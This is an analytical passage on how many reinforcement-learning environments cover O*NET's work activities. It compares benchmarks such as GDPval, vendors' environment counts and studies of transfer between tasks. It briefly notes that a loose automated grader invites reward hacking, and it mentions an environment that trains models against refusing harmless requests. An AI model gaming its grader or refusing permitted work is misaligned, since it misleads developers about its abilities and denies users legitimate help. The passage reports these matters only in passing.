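Physical work is also harder to separate at this level. Six GWAs have names that describe physical work: general physical activities, handling objects, controlling machines, operating vehicles, repairing mechanical equipment, and repairing electronic equipment. Removing them leaves 35, a cut of 15%, whereas 44% of task statements failed Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's physical test. Much of the difference comes from GWAs that sound suitable for software but include physical tasks, such as "Monitoring Processes, Materials, or Surroundings,"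 which includes checking whether bread is done.

### How GDPval covers most GWAs with 220 assignments

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows that relatively few assignments can cover most of the 41 activities. It contains 1,320 assignments, 30 for each of 44 occupations. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the occupations with the highest total pay in each, leaving out those where less than 60% of the work was digital. GPT-4o classified each occupation's duties as digital or not, and the researchers weighted the duties by O*NET's survey ratings.

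Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the assignments on their own work. They also matched each one to O*NET's task statements for their occupation, so that the set would cover a broad range of duties. The researchers report that the full set covers most of the work activities that O*NET tracks for each occupation.

The 220 GDPval assignments that OpenAI has published, five per occupation, represent 26 of the 41 generalized work activities (63%) but only 208 of 1,470 task statements (14%). The 1,470 are presumably the statements for GDPval's own occupations. The 208 are about 1% of O*NET's full list, so the share of American work that the assignments cover depends heavily on the level of description.

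The GWA figure is high partly because most assignments count towards several GWAs. Someone who writes a market report has to get information, analyse data, use a computer and document the results. One such assignment may be enough to represent an activity, whereas Mercor required five prompts for each task statement.

A few assignments per occupation can be enough to give some idea of whether a model can do the work, even if they leave out most of it. Training needs far more, because a model stops learning from an assignment once every attempt succeeds. Even the full set has only 30 assignments per occupation.

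GDPval's main grading method would also be impractical for training. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and each comparison takes over an hour on average. With eight attempts at each of the 1,320 assignments, one pass would require 10,560 comparisons, or about five years of full-time work for one person. OpenAI also built an automated grader for the published assignments. It agrees with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts. That may be good enough to compare models, but it would leave a lot of room for reward hacking in training.

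The assignments also leave out much of what makes a workplace hard to simulate. All the context comes with the prompt, and Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that requires proprietary software or communication between people. In one experiment, they shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Recruiters often have to get missing context by asking a manager what a vacancy involves, and practicing that would require a simulated manager.

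### What 43 benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) applied the GWAs to a much larger collection of tests, 43 benchmarks in which a model acts in an interactive setting and at least some assignments resemble real work. The benchmarks cover software engineering, office work, web browsing, science and social conversation, and two involve physical work.

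Together they contain 72,342 assignments, from which the researchers sampled 10,288. For each sampled assignment, GPT-5 picked all that applied from O*NET's 23 job families and 41 generalized work activities. When two people checked a sample of 90, agreement was about 90% for both job families and work activities.

The table converts some of the reported percentages into counts.

| Benchmark | Sampled assignments | Job families (of 23) | GWAs (of 41) |
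|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 11 | 24 |
| TheAgentCompany (a simulated software company) | 175 | 7 | 23 |
| Sotopia (simulated social situations) | 300 | 9 | 19 |
| SWE-bench (software bugs) | 300 | 3 | 7 |
| All 43 benchmarks | 10,288 | 13 | 35 |

GDPval has 24 GWAs here and 26 in OpenAI's own count, which is reasonably close for two separate classifications of the same assignments. The last row is more surprising, because the benchmarks miss ten of the 23 job families but only six of the GWAs. Wang and colleagues explain that a job family is specific to certain occupations while a GWA occurs in many, and that many GWAs apply equally to digital and physical work. A digital assignment can therefore count towards an activity that most people perform with their hands.

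Coverage of 35 GWAs also doesn't show how much work the benchmarks contain for each one. The researchers found that assignments were heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of employment by their estimate. Management received 1.4% of the assignments and legal work 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Among the GWAs, "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers" received a disproportionate share, while the 17 grouped under "Interacting with Others" received very little.

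One of their comparisons is weaker than it looks. They present the estimated employment shares of "Getting Information" (3.1%) and "Working with Computers" (2.4%) as small. They calculated these shares by multiplying the number of workers in each occupation by the importance of each activity. This divides total employment among 41 activities, so the average share is 2.4%, and neither activity is below average. The benchmarks are still lopsided, but the two activities they concentrate on aren't minor.

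The results also show why building one environment per GWA is awkward. About a third of the assignments involve at least four GWAs, and only 27% involve just one. TheAgentCompany simulates a single workplace, yet its assignments involve 23 GWAs. An activity such as "Getting Information" occurs in almost every workplace and, like reading documents, is usually part of other work.

### The case for a few dozen environments

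As with the 332 IWAs, the best argument for so small a count is that the matching rule matters less if training carries over well. Language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about software, law and accounting, so they may mostly need practice at general habits, such as checking a result before reporting it. A few dozen rich environments might provide enough of it.

Research on people gives this argument some support. Psychologists developed the forerunners of GWAs partly to work out which hiring tests suited which jobs. If a test predicted performance in some jobs, they expected it to work for other jobs with a similar profile of activities, even if nobody had tried it there. Peterson and colleagues cite studies that linked these profiles to basic aptitudes. Jobs with different tools can therefore call for similar abilities. But someone with an aptitude for clerical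 work still has to learn a new records system, even if they learn it more easily.

In GDPval, OpenAI gave its models much the same workspace for all 44 occupations, with web search, Python and programs for handling files. One general workspace can evidently support a lot of professional work, as long as the work does not involve specialist software or other people.

Forty-one environments would be enough only if improvement carried over to tools and data the model had never used in training, for example from blueprints and budgets to tax law. Improvement would also have to carry over from work that a program can check to work such as negotiation or coaching, where success depends on another person's reaction. And the model would have to learn each employer's own software and rules on the job, from manuals or colleagues.

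The environments would also need to be varied, or the model might learn the quirks of one setting instead of a general ability. Adding that variety could offset most of the work saved by building fewer environments. If a builder did this by putting 80 sets of tools and data into each environment, the total would again be about 3,300, under a different label.

Even if abilities transfer this well, the argument gives no reason to choose 41 environments. O*NET also groups the GWAs under nine headings, and groups those nine under four broader ones: information input, mental processes, work output and interacting with others. Peterson and colleagues thought the top four too broad to distinguish jobs, because all work involves taking in information, processing it and responding. A model whose abilities transferred perfectly would not need jobs to be distinguished, and one sufficiently varied environment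 could train it. If transfer is only partial, the number of environments needed depends on where transfer fails, which could be between two kinds of software or two kinds of grader. GWAs don't specify the software or the grader.

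## One environment per application or simulated workplace: how builders count

Builders usually start from software, which none of O*NET's four levels specifies. A builder copies a spreadsheet program, packages a code repository or fills a simulated company with documents, and then writes training tasks for it. Builders often publish how many environments and training tasks they have, but these counts are hard to compare because one builder's environment may be a single bug while another's covers a whole type of work.

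### One release, three sizes

Prime Intellect, which sells infrastructure for AI training, put "365,000+ Environments" in the full title of its July 2026 post *Scaling Agentic RL*, but describes the same items as tasks in the text. The company took 23 existing collections, which it calls tasksets, and adapted them to load and run the same way. About 198,000 of the training tasks involve software engineering, 28,600 involve typing commands into a terminal, and 137,600 are questions that require searching for information.

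The post also counts about 135,000 container images, the stored files from which a computer starts a fresh container. Some of the roughly 227,000 software and terminal training tasks presumably share an image. Sharing is easy in one collection, SWE-smith, because it inserts different bugs into the same working repository. The release could therefore be said to contain 23, 135,000 or 365,000 environments, depending on what is counted as one.

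The matching rule would give a different count again, of about three environments for search. Prime Intellect divides an environment into a taskset, a harness (the program that connects the model to its tools) and a runtime (the machine or container where the tools run). Most of the search tasksets contain only questions and scoring, so the user has to supply a search tool. With web search added, nearly all of the 137,600 training tasks use the same tool and differ mainly in whether the grader checks a short answer or a whole table. One collection has its own search tool for a fixed set of 100,195 documents.

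The software collections would shrink much less, because the rule counts unrelated repositories separately. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a language model, describes over 10,000 environments built from thousands of repositories, so each repository supplied only a few. The count under the rule would still be in the thousands, but nearly all of those environments would simulate programmers' work.

Many published training tasks are also faulty. Prime Intellect checked whether the tests in several collections passed with the known fix applied and failed without it. After these checks, 4,522 of 4,578 tasks remained in one collection and 2,232 of 4,703 in another. In a third, SWE-rebench-V2, 6,275 of 32,079 remained after checks and filtering. The total of 365,000 still includes all 32,079.

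Other builders count the same collections differently. Prime Intellect treats TMax as one taskset with 14,600 training tasks, whereas *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes it as a pool of 14,399 environments, about 3,500 of which passed its checks for quality and difficulty. OpenEnv's catalogue of ready-made environments, *Environments*, has one entry for the game Snake and one for Agent World Model, a collection of 1,000 simulated services, so counting entries would give the two equal weight.

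### What model developers count

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports 1,827 environments with 4,417 training tasks, or about 2.4 tasks each. Its totals of more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts give a ratio of about 47 because the prompt total includes another 80,850 tasks that use real tools for web search, coding and data analysis. The environment total also leaves out tens of thousands of environments that DeepSeek built for repairing software. If each of the 24,667 coding tasks had its own environment, the overall ratio would be about three prompts per environment.

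A language model built the 1,827 environments. Given a category such as travel planning, it collected data on things like hotels and restaurants, stored it in a database, and wrote tools for looking it up. It then wrote a training task with a solution and a checking program, and gradually made the task harder, adding tools when necessary. DeepSeek kept only the training tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. These environments fit this report's definition fairly well, since each has its own tools and data and can support several training tasks.

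*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes over 10,000 environments in more than 20 domains. For each domain, a program generated more than 60 tools and the databases behind them. To build each environment, the program picked a chain of tools, filled in the data they needed, and wrote a single training task that used the chain. It then added tools until the environment had at least 20. Environments from one domain draw on the same tools and database layouts, so the matching rule would merge many of them, and the total could be closer to 20 than to 10,000.

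The Meituan team also mentions up to 32,000 environments running at once. These must include several copies of the same environment, because reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each training task. A figure like this measures computing capacity and shouldn't go into a count of simulated work.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) uses "environment" much more broadly. The company trained its model on 21 environments and 37 datasets covering mathematics, coding, science, safety, tool use and other subjects. One environment checks formal proofs, and another trains the model not to refuse harmless requests. NVIDIA's 21 environments may contain as much training material as Meituan's 10,000, but there is no way to tell from the two totals.

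Three more collections fall between these extremes. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes the 1,000 simulated services in the OpenEnv catalogue, which cover areas such as shopping, finance and travel. *EnvSched* (2026), a paper on choosing tasks during training, gives figures for EnvScaler, a collection of 191 program-generated environments. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) sets up 200 real software applications for models to operate by mouse and keyboard.

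| Collection | Environments | Training tasks | Tasks per environment | What counts as an environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | Over 10,000 | Over 10,000 | 1 | A selection of one domain's tools, with data and one training task |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,827 | 4,417 | 2.4 | A database and tools for one category of work |
| Agent World Model | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | A simulated service with code, a database and tools |
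| EnvScaler | 191 | About 7,000 | About 37 | A program skeleton that can have many starting states |
| Gym-Anything | 200 applications | 12,103 | About 61 | One or more applications in a particular starting state |

The ratio of 61 in the last row comes from counting each application as one environment, which is closer to how this report uses the term. Aggarwal and colleagues include the starting state in their definition of an environment, and they call the whole collection 12,103 "tasks and environments".

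The ratios also change when developers discard training tasks. *Rufus-Air* (2026) started with the 10,000 training tasks in Agent World Model and kept about 2,000, or two per environment. The rest had no known solution or were too easy or too hard for the model.

Builders can also raise the ratio of tasks to environments. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 software training tasks, some of them made by putting new bugs into code that already had a working environment. *TRON* (2026) has 520 environments for visual reasoning, each a program that generates new puzzles and their answers at ten levels of difficulty. Only computing power limits how many tasks these programs can generate, so a ratio would be meaningless for *TRON*.

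A training task can also belong to more than one environment. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts training tasks, environments and attempts at each combination separately, so the same instruction can appear in several environments. A request to schedule an interview, for example, could appear in two different calendar programs. Reporting a collection this way is sensible because a developer can add instructions without adding environments, or the reverse.

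### What suppliers sell

In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody, Mercor's chief executive, divides an environment into three parts. A "world" is all the messages, documents and spreadsheets that a real project or company would have. The "apps" are replicas of programs such as Salesforce or Microsoft 365. The "tasks" are prompts with graders, which is also how this report uses the word.

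In his example, lawyers from large firms write a legal scenario based on a project they worked on, and outline the emails, messages and files it would have produced. Language models help write these documents, and Mercor loads them into a copy of Google Workspace. The task in one prompt is to compare the maximum liability of an oil tanker company with that of another firm. The lawyers also write a marking scheme, and Mercor checks it by scoring several attempts and reviewing whether the scores make sense.

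A supplier could count worlds, apps or training tasks, and the number of each can grow without the others. The same copy of Google Workspace can hold a second legal case or a bank's files, and one case can support dozens of questions. If Mercor wrote a second oil liability case, the matching rule would treat it as a new starting state, because the apps, kinds of document and kind of grader would be the same. This is a weakness of the rule, because lawyers would still have to plan and check the new case, so a low count of environments can leave out a lot of expert work.

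Mercor mostly charges by the training task. In Sequoia Capital's transcript, Foody says some leading labs might buy 50,000 training tasks a month. That would be 600,000 a year, or about 32 for each of O*NET's task statements. But labs presumably don't spread their purchases evenly across those statements, and many of the training tasks may test much the same work.

*RL Environments are Worthless*, by another supplier, Chakra Labs, goes further and claims that labs buy tasks, not environments. It compares training to preparing for the SAT, the American university entrance test, with the environment as a book of practice tests, the tasks as the questions, and the graders as the answer key. It argues that a copy of the DoorDash delivery app is useless without good tasks, just as the book is useless without good questions. It considers tasks good if they are realistic, reliable to score, hard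 to cheat on, and hard enough that a model with five attempts at each solves fewer than 30% of them.

Lab and supplier practices offer some support for this. Mercor's pricing fits it, and so does *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), which describes training NVIDIA's model on five of Surge AI's datasets. Dataset names like "Complex Constraints" and "Enterprise Document Reasoning" describe kinds of work rather than applications.

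Still, both Mercor and Chakra Labs have something to sell. Mercor has a large network of experts, so it benefits if labs believe that only people can write good training tasks. Chakra Labs sells task design and competes with companies that advertise realistic replicas. Invoices also don't reliably show what the seller had to build, because the price of a training task can include part of the cost of the replica it runs in.

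Chakra Labs explains that labs need replicas because the shops and menus on the real DoorDash change all the time, so a question with a correct answer today may have none next month. A lab that buys only training tasks still needs a stable copy of DoorDash. Training tasks are also a poor unit for measuring how much of an economy is covered, because there is no limit to how many someone can write, whereas the number of kinds of software that people use at work is finite.

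### Why applications cut across O*NET's activities

Application replicas don't correspond to any of O*NET's four levels. The grid below shows six DWAs and five applications that an employer might use for them. The entries are an illustration based on the wording of the activities and their task statements, and not O*NET data.

| DWA | Applicant database | Job board | Mail and calendar | Spreadsheet | Personnel records |
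|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administer personnel recruitment or hiring activities | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Recruit personnel | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Conduct eligibility or selection interviews | Yes | | Yes | | |
| Prepare operational reports | Yes | | | Yes | |
| Analyze financial records to improve budgeting or planning | | | | Yes | |
| Calculate shipping costs | | | | Yes | |

The first DWA needs four applications, so a builder who replicated only one would leave out most of the activity. The spreadsheet serves three DWAs, and two of them have nothing to do with recruiting. A builder who made a separate spreadsheet for each would do the same work three times. Counting by the broader IWAs or GWAs wouldn't help, because O*NET groups activities by purpose, and people use spreadsheets for many purposes.

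The grid contains six environments if counted by row and five if counted by column. A builder who put all five applications into one simulated office could count the whole grid as one environment. The matching rule gives at least five, and more if any application needs more than one kind of grader.

A model also couldn't practise a recruiter's duties in sequence across five separate replicas unless they shared the same people and dates. The grid covers only software applications, so it leaves out the simulated applicant that interviewing requires.

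### Whether O*NET's software lists fit better

O*NET's lists of software for each occupation might be a better starting point than its activities. The file documented in *Software Skills* has 31,821 rows, each pairing one occupation with one product, for an average of about 34 products for each of the 923 occupations.

The number of distinct products is lower, because a program used in 50 occupations has 50 rows. The documentation doesn't give this number, but anyone can get it by removing repeated names from the file. O*NET's November 2023 list of 162 "Hot Technologies", based on job advertisements, allows an estimate of the upper limit. The list had over 11,400 links to occupations, or about 70 per technology. If those products still account for as many rows, about 20,400 rows remain. Even if each of those rows named a different product, the total would be about 20,600 products.

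O*NET's files don't link the software to duties, so someone would have to add those links, by hand or with a language model, before the list could show which parts of a job a replica covers.

Aggarwal and colleagues started with O*NET's occupations but made their own list of software. They had a language model with web search find the programs that each occupation uses, then removed duplicates and products that didn't exist. This left about 16,600 applications in about 1,400 categories. At one environment per application, there would be nearly as many environments as O*NET has task statements, though that is a coincidence.

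Counting every application makes little sense because many do the same job. A human resources specialist, for example, uses only the few of the 68 listed human resources products that their employer has bought. Counting one environment per category would reduce the total to about 1,400, which is between O*NET's numbers of intermediate and detailed work activities. This assumes that a model trained on one applicant database could use another.

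Aggarwal and colleagues made a similar assumption. They could use only software that was free, had a graphical interface, and ran without an online account or special hardware. About 3,400 applications qualified, and the researchers replaced others with the closest alternative in the same category. A supplier that writes its own replicas can also imitate programs it can't install.

They then estimated how much economic output each application supports:

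output of an application = sum over occupations of (output of the occupation × share of work on computers × the category's share of computer work × the application's share of its category)

Suppose an occupation produces $100 billion a year, people do 80% of its work on computers, 40% of that computer work is in spreadsheets, and one program has 70% of spreadsheet use. The occupation then adds $22.4 billion to that program's total. A language model estimated the last two shares, so small differences in the ranking mean little. But the estimates are probably good enough to distinguish widely used office software from a program that only a few laboratories use.

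The researchers chose 200 of the 3,400 applications, as many as their computing budget allowed. They started with the applications with the highest estimated output, then added others to cover all 22 major groups of occupations. A language model installed each application and loaded it with realistic data, and a second model checked screenshots and logs for mistakes. Each environment has one script for installing the software, one for loading the data, and one for setting up the individual training task. Training tasks for the same application share the first two scripts, so the design groups tasks in nearly the same way as the matching rule.

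The 200 applications span 22 groups of occupations, an average of about nine per group. A group such as healthcare contains dozens of occupations, many of which use specialist programs, so the applications don't necessarily cover each group's work. Similarly, the benchmarks that touched most of the GWAs didn't necessarily cover the work within them.

O*NET's occupations match simulated workplaces more closely than they match applications, but still only loosely. Human resources specialists, assistants and managers could all work in one simulated office with the same applicant database, so three occupations might need only one workplace. One occupation might also need more than one workplace, because a human resources specialist in a hospital checks nursing licences while one at a farm business hires seasonal workers, and the two would need different records. One workplace per occupation would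 give 923 workplaces, but these would include a separate university for each subject that O*NET's teachers teach.

A builder can work out from an occupation, but not from a list of software, who else should be in the simulation. When Foody asks people how much of their work involves others, most say 60 or 70%, but he estimates that only about 1% of AI evaluations test this. These figures are informal, and Foody plans to sell "virtual coworkers". Still, copying every program on a recruiter's computer wouldn't supply the simulated manager and applicants that the job also requires.

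## How far training in one environment carries over to other work

Counts as low as 332 or 41 make sense only if practice in one environment also improves a model at work it has never practised. If training on one task statement made a model just as good at every other task in the same DWA, a lab would need only one environment for that DWA, regardless of the matching rule. The same reasoning applies to IWAs and GWAs. If the model improved only at the task statement it trained on, the lab would need thousands of environments.

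Researchers have measured this kind of improvement, called transfer, many times since 2025. They have mostly tested whether it extends to new records, new software or a new subject. No published experiment seems to have measured it between O*NET's groups.

### A test based on O*NET's groups

A lab could settle the question by training a model on some of the task statements in one DWA, then testing it on statements it hasn't practised: some from the same DWA, some from elsewhere in the same IWA, some from elsewhere in the same GWA, and some from outside that GWA.

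The raw gains on these four sets would be hard to compare, because some work is harder or leaves less room for improvement. The lab should therefore also train separate copies of the model directly on each kind of test work, with the same amount of computing, and calculate:

transfer from A to B = (score on B after training on A − starting score on B) / (score on B after training on B − starting score on B)

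A result of 1 means training on A helped with B as much as training on B itself. Zero means it didn't help, and a negative number means it made performance on B worse. If the average were 0.9 within a DWA, 0.4 in the rest of the IWA and 0.1 beyond that, one environment per DWA would be a sensible rule. If it fell gradually from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.4, no level would stand out, and the right number of environments would depend on how much of the benefit a lab was willing to give up.

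Statements in one DWA often use the same software, so a high result within a DWA might have nothing to do with O*NET's grouping. The test needs to vary the two separately. The recruiting example supplies cases for all four combinations, if the training statement is the human resources specialists' duty to match applicants with job requirements:

| | Same applicant database | Different software |
|---|---|---|
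| Same DWA | Human resources assistants evaluate applications for eligibility | Compliance officers give written licence exams |
| Different GWA | Human resources specialists coordinate recruitment | A clerk calculates the cost of shipping a package |

If the model improves more at coordinating recruitment than at giving licence exams, shared software matters more than a shared detailed work activity (DWA) for how far training carries over, and a lab should count software applications instead of activities.

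The test would also have to be large. When models pass about 30% of the time, it takes roughly 1,000 test prompts to measure the difference between two of them with a standard error of two percentage points. Four sets of test work would need 4,000 prompts, and the lab would have to repeat the test for perhaps 20 DWAs before drawing conclusions about all 2,087. Running each prompt several times would somewhat reduce the number needed.

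*WorkGenesis* (2026) comes closest to this. Its pipeline generated 20,000 pieces of work from 65 O*NET occupations, and the researchers recorded the language model GLM-5.2 doing all of them. Their smaller model, Fx-Work-35B, then beat other models of about its size on three benchmarks of professional work, including GDPval. This is good evidence that work generated from O*NET makes useful training material, but it is little evidence about transfer between O*NET's groups, because the competing models differ from Fx-Work-35B in much more than the occupations they were trained on.

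An easier version of the test could use existing benchmarks. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 label benchmark assignments by job family and GWA. A lab could label the assignments in its own test results the same way, then compare gains on assignments that share a GWA with the training work with gains on those that don't. This wouldn't distinguish DWAs or IWAs, though, and many assignments belong to several GWAs.

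It would also help to know what kind of improvement carries over. A model might do better on unfamiliar duties because it has learned to produce tidier files, without understanding the work any better. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) sorts GDPval's marking criteria into five categories of quality and calculates the share that a model meets in each. An O*NET test could report results the same way.

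### From new records to new software

The nearest form of transfer is to new data in the same environment. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained small language models to answer questions by searching a fictional world, then tested them in other fictional worlds that shared no facts with the first. At every level of difficulty, the models scored as well in the new worlds as in the old one, as long as the worlds were the same size. They had evidently learned how to search rather than just memorizing answers. This supports the part of the matching rule that counts two pieces of work as one if they differ only in starting state and prompt.

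New designs of the same tool are a step further from the training environment. In *Echoverse*, a Microsoft study of models that operate websites, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues built one set of training sites around date pickers and another around search filters. They tested whether a model that had practised on some designs could operate others, such as a calendar in the form of a scroll wheel. They also tested each model on the control it hadn't practised, and the last column shows the transfer formula applied to those results.

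| Tested on | Start | After training on this control | After training on the other control | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date pickers, designs from the training set | 60.0% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 0.58 |
| Date pickers, new designs | 34.0% | 54.0% | 50.7% | 0.84 |
| Filters, designs from the training set | 76.0% | 84.0% | 78.0% | 0.25 |
| Filters, new designs | 62.8% | 84.1% | 82.1% | 0.91 |

On new designs, practice with the wrong control helped almost as much as practice with the right one, so most of what carried over must have been general skill at operating web forms. Practicing with the right control mattered much more on the designs covered in training. A lab that wants a model to handle any software it encounters could therefore use fewer environments than a lab that wants high reliability on a particular program.

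These smaller models learned by copying GPT-5.4's successful attempts, not by reinforcement learning. The results may not hold in the same proportions when a model learns from its own attempts.

In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning and tested transfer to entirely different applications. Corecraft simulates customer support at a fictional computer parts shop. It has over 2,500 records of 14 types, including orders, warranties and support tickets, and 23 tools for working with them. For example, the model might have to determine whether a customer's parts are compatible. To answer well, it must check the order, find the conflict, suggest a replacement and recalculate the price.

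The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a large open model, on 1,000 training tasks, with 16 attempts at each. A judging model scored every attempt by the share of an expert's criteria that it met. After one pass through the training set, the model met all the criteria on 36.8% of 150 new Corecraft tasks, up from 25.4%. It also improved on benchmarks from other developers:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
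|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service for another shop) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| BFCL Parallel (calling several tools at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL Simple (calling one tool) | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Toolathlon (108 long tasks in 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The Toolathlon result is the most interesting because the benchmark's tasks include marking coursework and managing servers. The gain is also unlikely to be chance. The researchers ran the benchmark three times, and the number of tasks the model solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19.

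The size of the transfer is harder to judge. In percentage points, the gain on Toolathlon was about 60% of the gain on Corecraft. But training eliminated 15% of the model's failures on Corecraft, 8% on Toolathlon and 24% on the other shop's customer service, so by that measure it helped more in the other shop than on Corecraft. Training a second copy of the model directly on each benchmark's kind of work would have given a proper basis for comparison.

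Mehta and colleagues think the gains were broadest in work structured like Corecraft's, such as finding data in several steps and applying rules to it. Their breakdown of Toolathlon shows the trained model passing 37.8% of data analysis and finance tasks but only 8.3% of tasks in Notion, a note-taking program. The breakdown doesn't give the untrained model's scores, so the finance tasks may just have been easier.

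The researchers also credit Corecraft's realism for the carryover to other work, but they didn't train the model in a less realistic environment for comparison, which they list as future work. Long practice with tools in any environment might have worked as well. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells environments like this, so they had a reason to favour the explanation that makes Corecraft valuable.

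*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) tested transfer between kinds of work that are even less alike. Its 363 training tasks came from 27 categories of office work, such as editing spreadsheets, managing calendars and finding files, and programs checked the final state of the files and services. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model improved at it. The two kinds of work use different tools and subject matter, but both require a model to keep track of a long job in which earlier steps affect later ones.

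Scheduling a meeting and fixing a bug are also far apart in O*NET. If practice at one helps with the other, even a GWA is too narrow a unit to describe part of what a model learns. But the model presumably still needs some practice with code to become good at fixing bugs, just as Microsoft's models needed practice with particular filters to do best on them.

### More environments, or more practice in the same ones

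It is hard to tell how much a hundred more environments would add to the gains from one, partly because the term "environment scaling" is ambiguous. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for recording more attempts at a fixed set of tasks, writing more tasks under the same rules, and building new worlds with different rules. Only building new worlds increases the number of environments.

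Procgen, a set of 16 video games that OpenAI released in 2019, generates new levels automatically. Agents that had practised on only a few levels did badly on new ones, and in some games they needed thousands of practice levels before they did as well on new levels as on practised ones. New levels are new starting states in the same game, so the results showed that varied practice helps within an environment, but not that learning one game helps with another.

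Most recent work that varies the number of environments used to train language models finds that more are better. *RLVE* (2025) built 400 environments that generate reasoning problems, which get harder as the model improves. Training on more environments consistently improved results on environments left out of training. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score across four areas rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with 1,978, though the gains shrank after about 500.

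*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, but on weak evidence. It compared training on 50, 75 and 85 environments and found a larger gain from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. The first increase added 25 environments and the second added ten, so we'd expect the second gain to be smaller even if every environment were equally useful.

Larger collections usually also contain more training tasks, which could explain some of the improvement. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) avoids this problem by using fewer problems in the more varied collection. One copy of a small Llama model trained on 25,000 real programming contest problems. Another trained on 20,000 artificial problems divided among four environments, which required different kinds of reasoning about programs. The second copy did better on mathematics tests, which neither had trained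 on. The artificial problems also differed from the real ones in other ways, so variety may not explain all of the difference in scores.

Pandya and colleagues varied the amount of practice and the number of environments separately. When they increased the number of recorded attempts from 6,400 to about 20,000 on the same websites, the model kept improving on those sites, but its score on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses real public websites, rose only from 54.8% to 55.6%. On a second such benchmark, its score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. When they added websites instead, the WebVoyager score kept rising and was highest with the full set of twelve. They conclude that a model can learn only a limited amount of transferable skill from each environment, and that further practice mostly improves what it can already do there.

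This is the best evidence so far for counting environments separately from training tasks. If a supplier writes another thousand prompts for an old spreadsheet, a model trained on them may get better at spreadsheets without improving much at other work.

More variety can also make a model worse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, collected 200 environments that show their state as images and trained models on increasing numbers of them with the same total amount of computing. Scores rose and fell irregularly as the number of environments grew. Each added environment leaves less practice for the others, and learning one can also interfere with learning another.

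To measure the interference, the researchers compared a single model trained on all the environments with specialist models trained on one environment each. The single model averaged 43.2%, and the specialists averaged 48.4%. When the researchers replaced the images with text and kept the rules the same, the single model averaged 69.5% and the specialists 70.4%, so there was almost no interference. This matters for a count of environments because many replicas of office software require a model to work from screenshots.

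Zhu and colleagues then looked for a smaller set that would do the same job. They recorded 40 attempts in each environment, and GPT-5 divided the attempts into steps such as "identifying the target position". Combining similar steps produced a list of 72 core abilities. A program then chose environments one at a time, picking the one with the highest value of:

gain = λ₁ × new abilities − λ₂ × redundancy − λ₃ × conflict

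Redundancy measures how closely the abilities in an environment resemble those in one already chosen. Conflict measures how much training in the two environments would push the model's weights in opposite directions. The three λ constants set how much each part matters. Thirty environments were enough to cover all 72 abilities, and training on them could give better results than training on all 200.

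Someone could do the same for office work, and it might give a better unit than any O*NET level. Two activities would belong together if a model needed the same abilities for both, whatever their names. But somebody has to build the environments and record attempts in them before they can list the abilities. O*NET's lists already exist, so they are more useful for planning what to build. The number 72 also depends on how finely GPT-5 divided the attempts, much as O*NET's counts depend on how finely its editors divided the work.

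Connecting environments may matter as much as adding them. *CompoWorld* (2026) trained two models on the same number of environments and the same number of recorded attempts, 1,000 each. One model's recordings came from separate environments, and the other's came from environments combined into larger ones. The second model did better in all four comparisons, including 17.5% against 9.6% on a banking benchmark and 33.3% against 12.8% on AutomationBench. On two benchmarks, the model trained in separate environments did slightly worse than it did without that training.

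This result also came from training by imitation, and the improvement may be due to the longer and harder tasks that combined environments allow. Still, it supports combining the programs a recruiter uses into one simulated office. A supplier who did so would report fewer environments but probably have a better product.

### Whether depth matters more than number

Pandya and colleagues argue that the number of environments matters less than what each one contains. They call a simulated application deep if a model can complete every workflow in its training tasks from start to finish and the grader can check the effects in the application's database. A lodging website with no way to set the number of guests would be shallow, even if it had many pages.

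The study's twelve simulations include email, online banking, health records, a music service and a lodging site, as well as the two sets of practice sites for date pickers and filters. Training on about 21,000 successful attempts by GPT-5.4 raised a small model's average score from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4 itself. Most of this gain came on applications the model had practised. On real websites, the small model gained three to eight percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the browser set-up.

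To test the effect of depth, the researchers built a shallow and a deep simulation of both Allrecipes, a recipe site, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Tasks in the shallow versions were short and self-contained, while in the deep versions an early choice affected what the model could do later. The researchers then tested the models on the real sites.

| Real website | No extra training | Shallow simulation | Deep simulation |
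|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Hugging Face | 48% | 48% | 65% |

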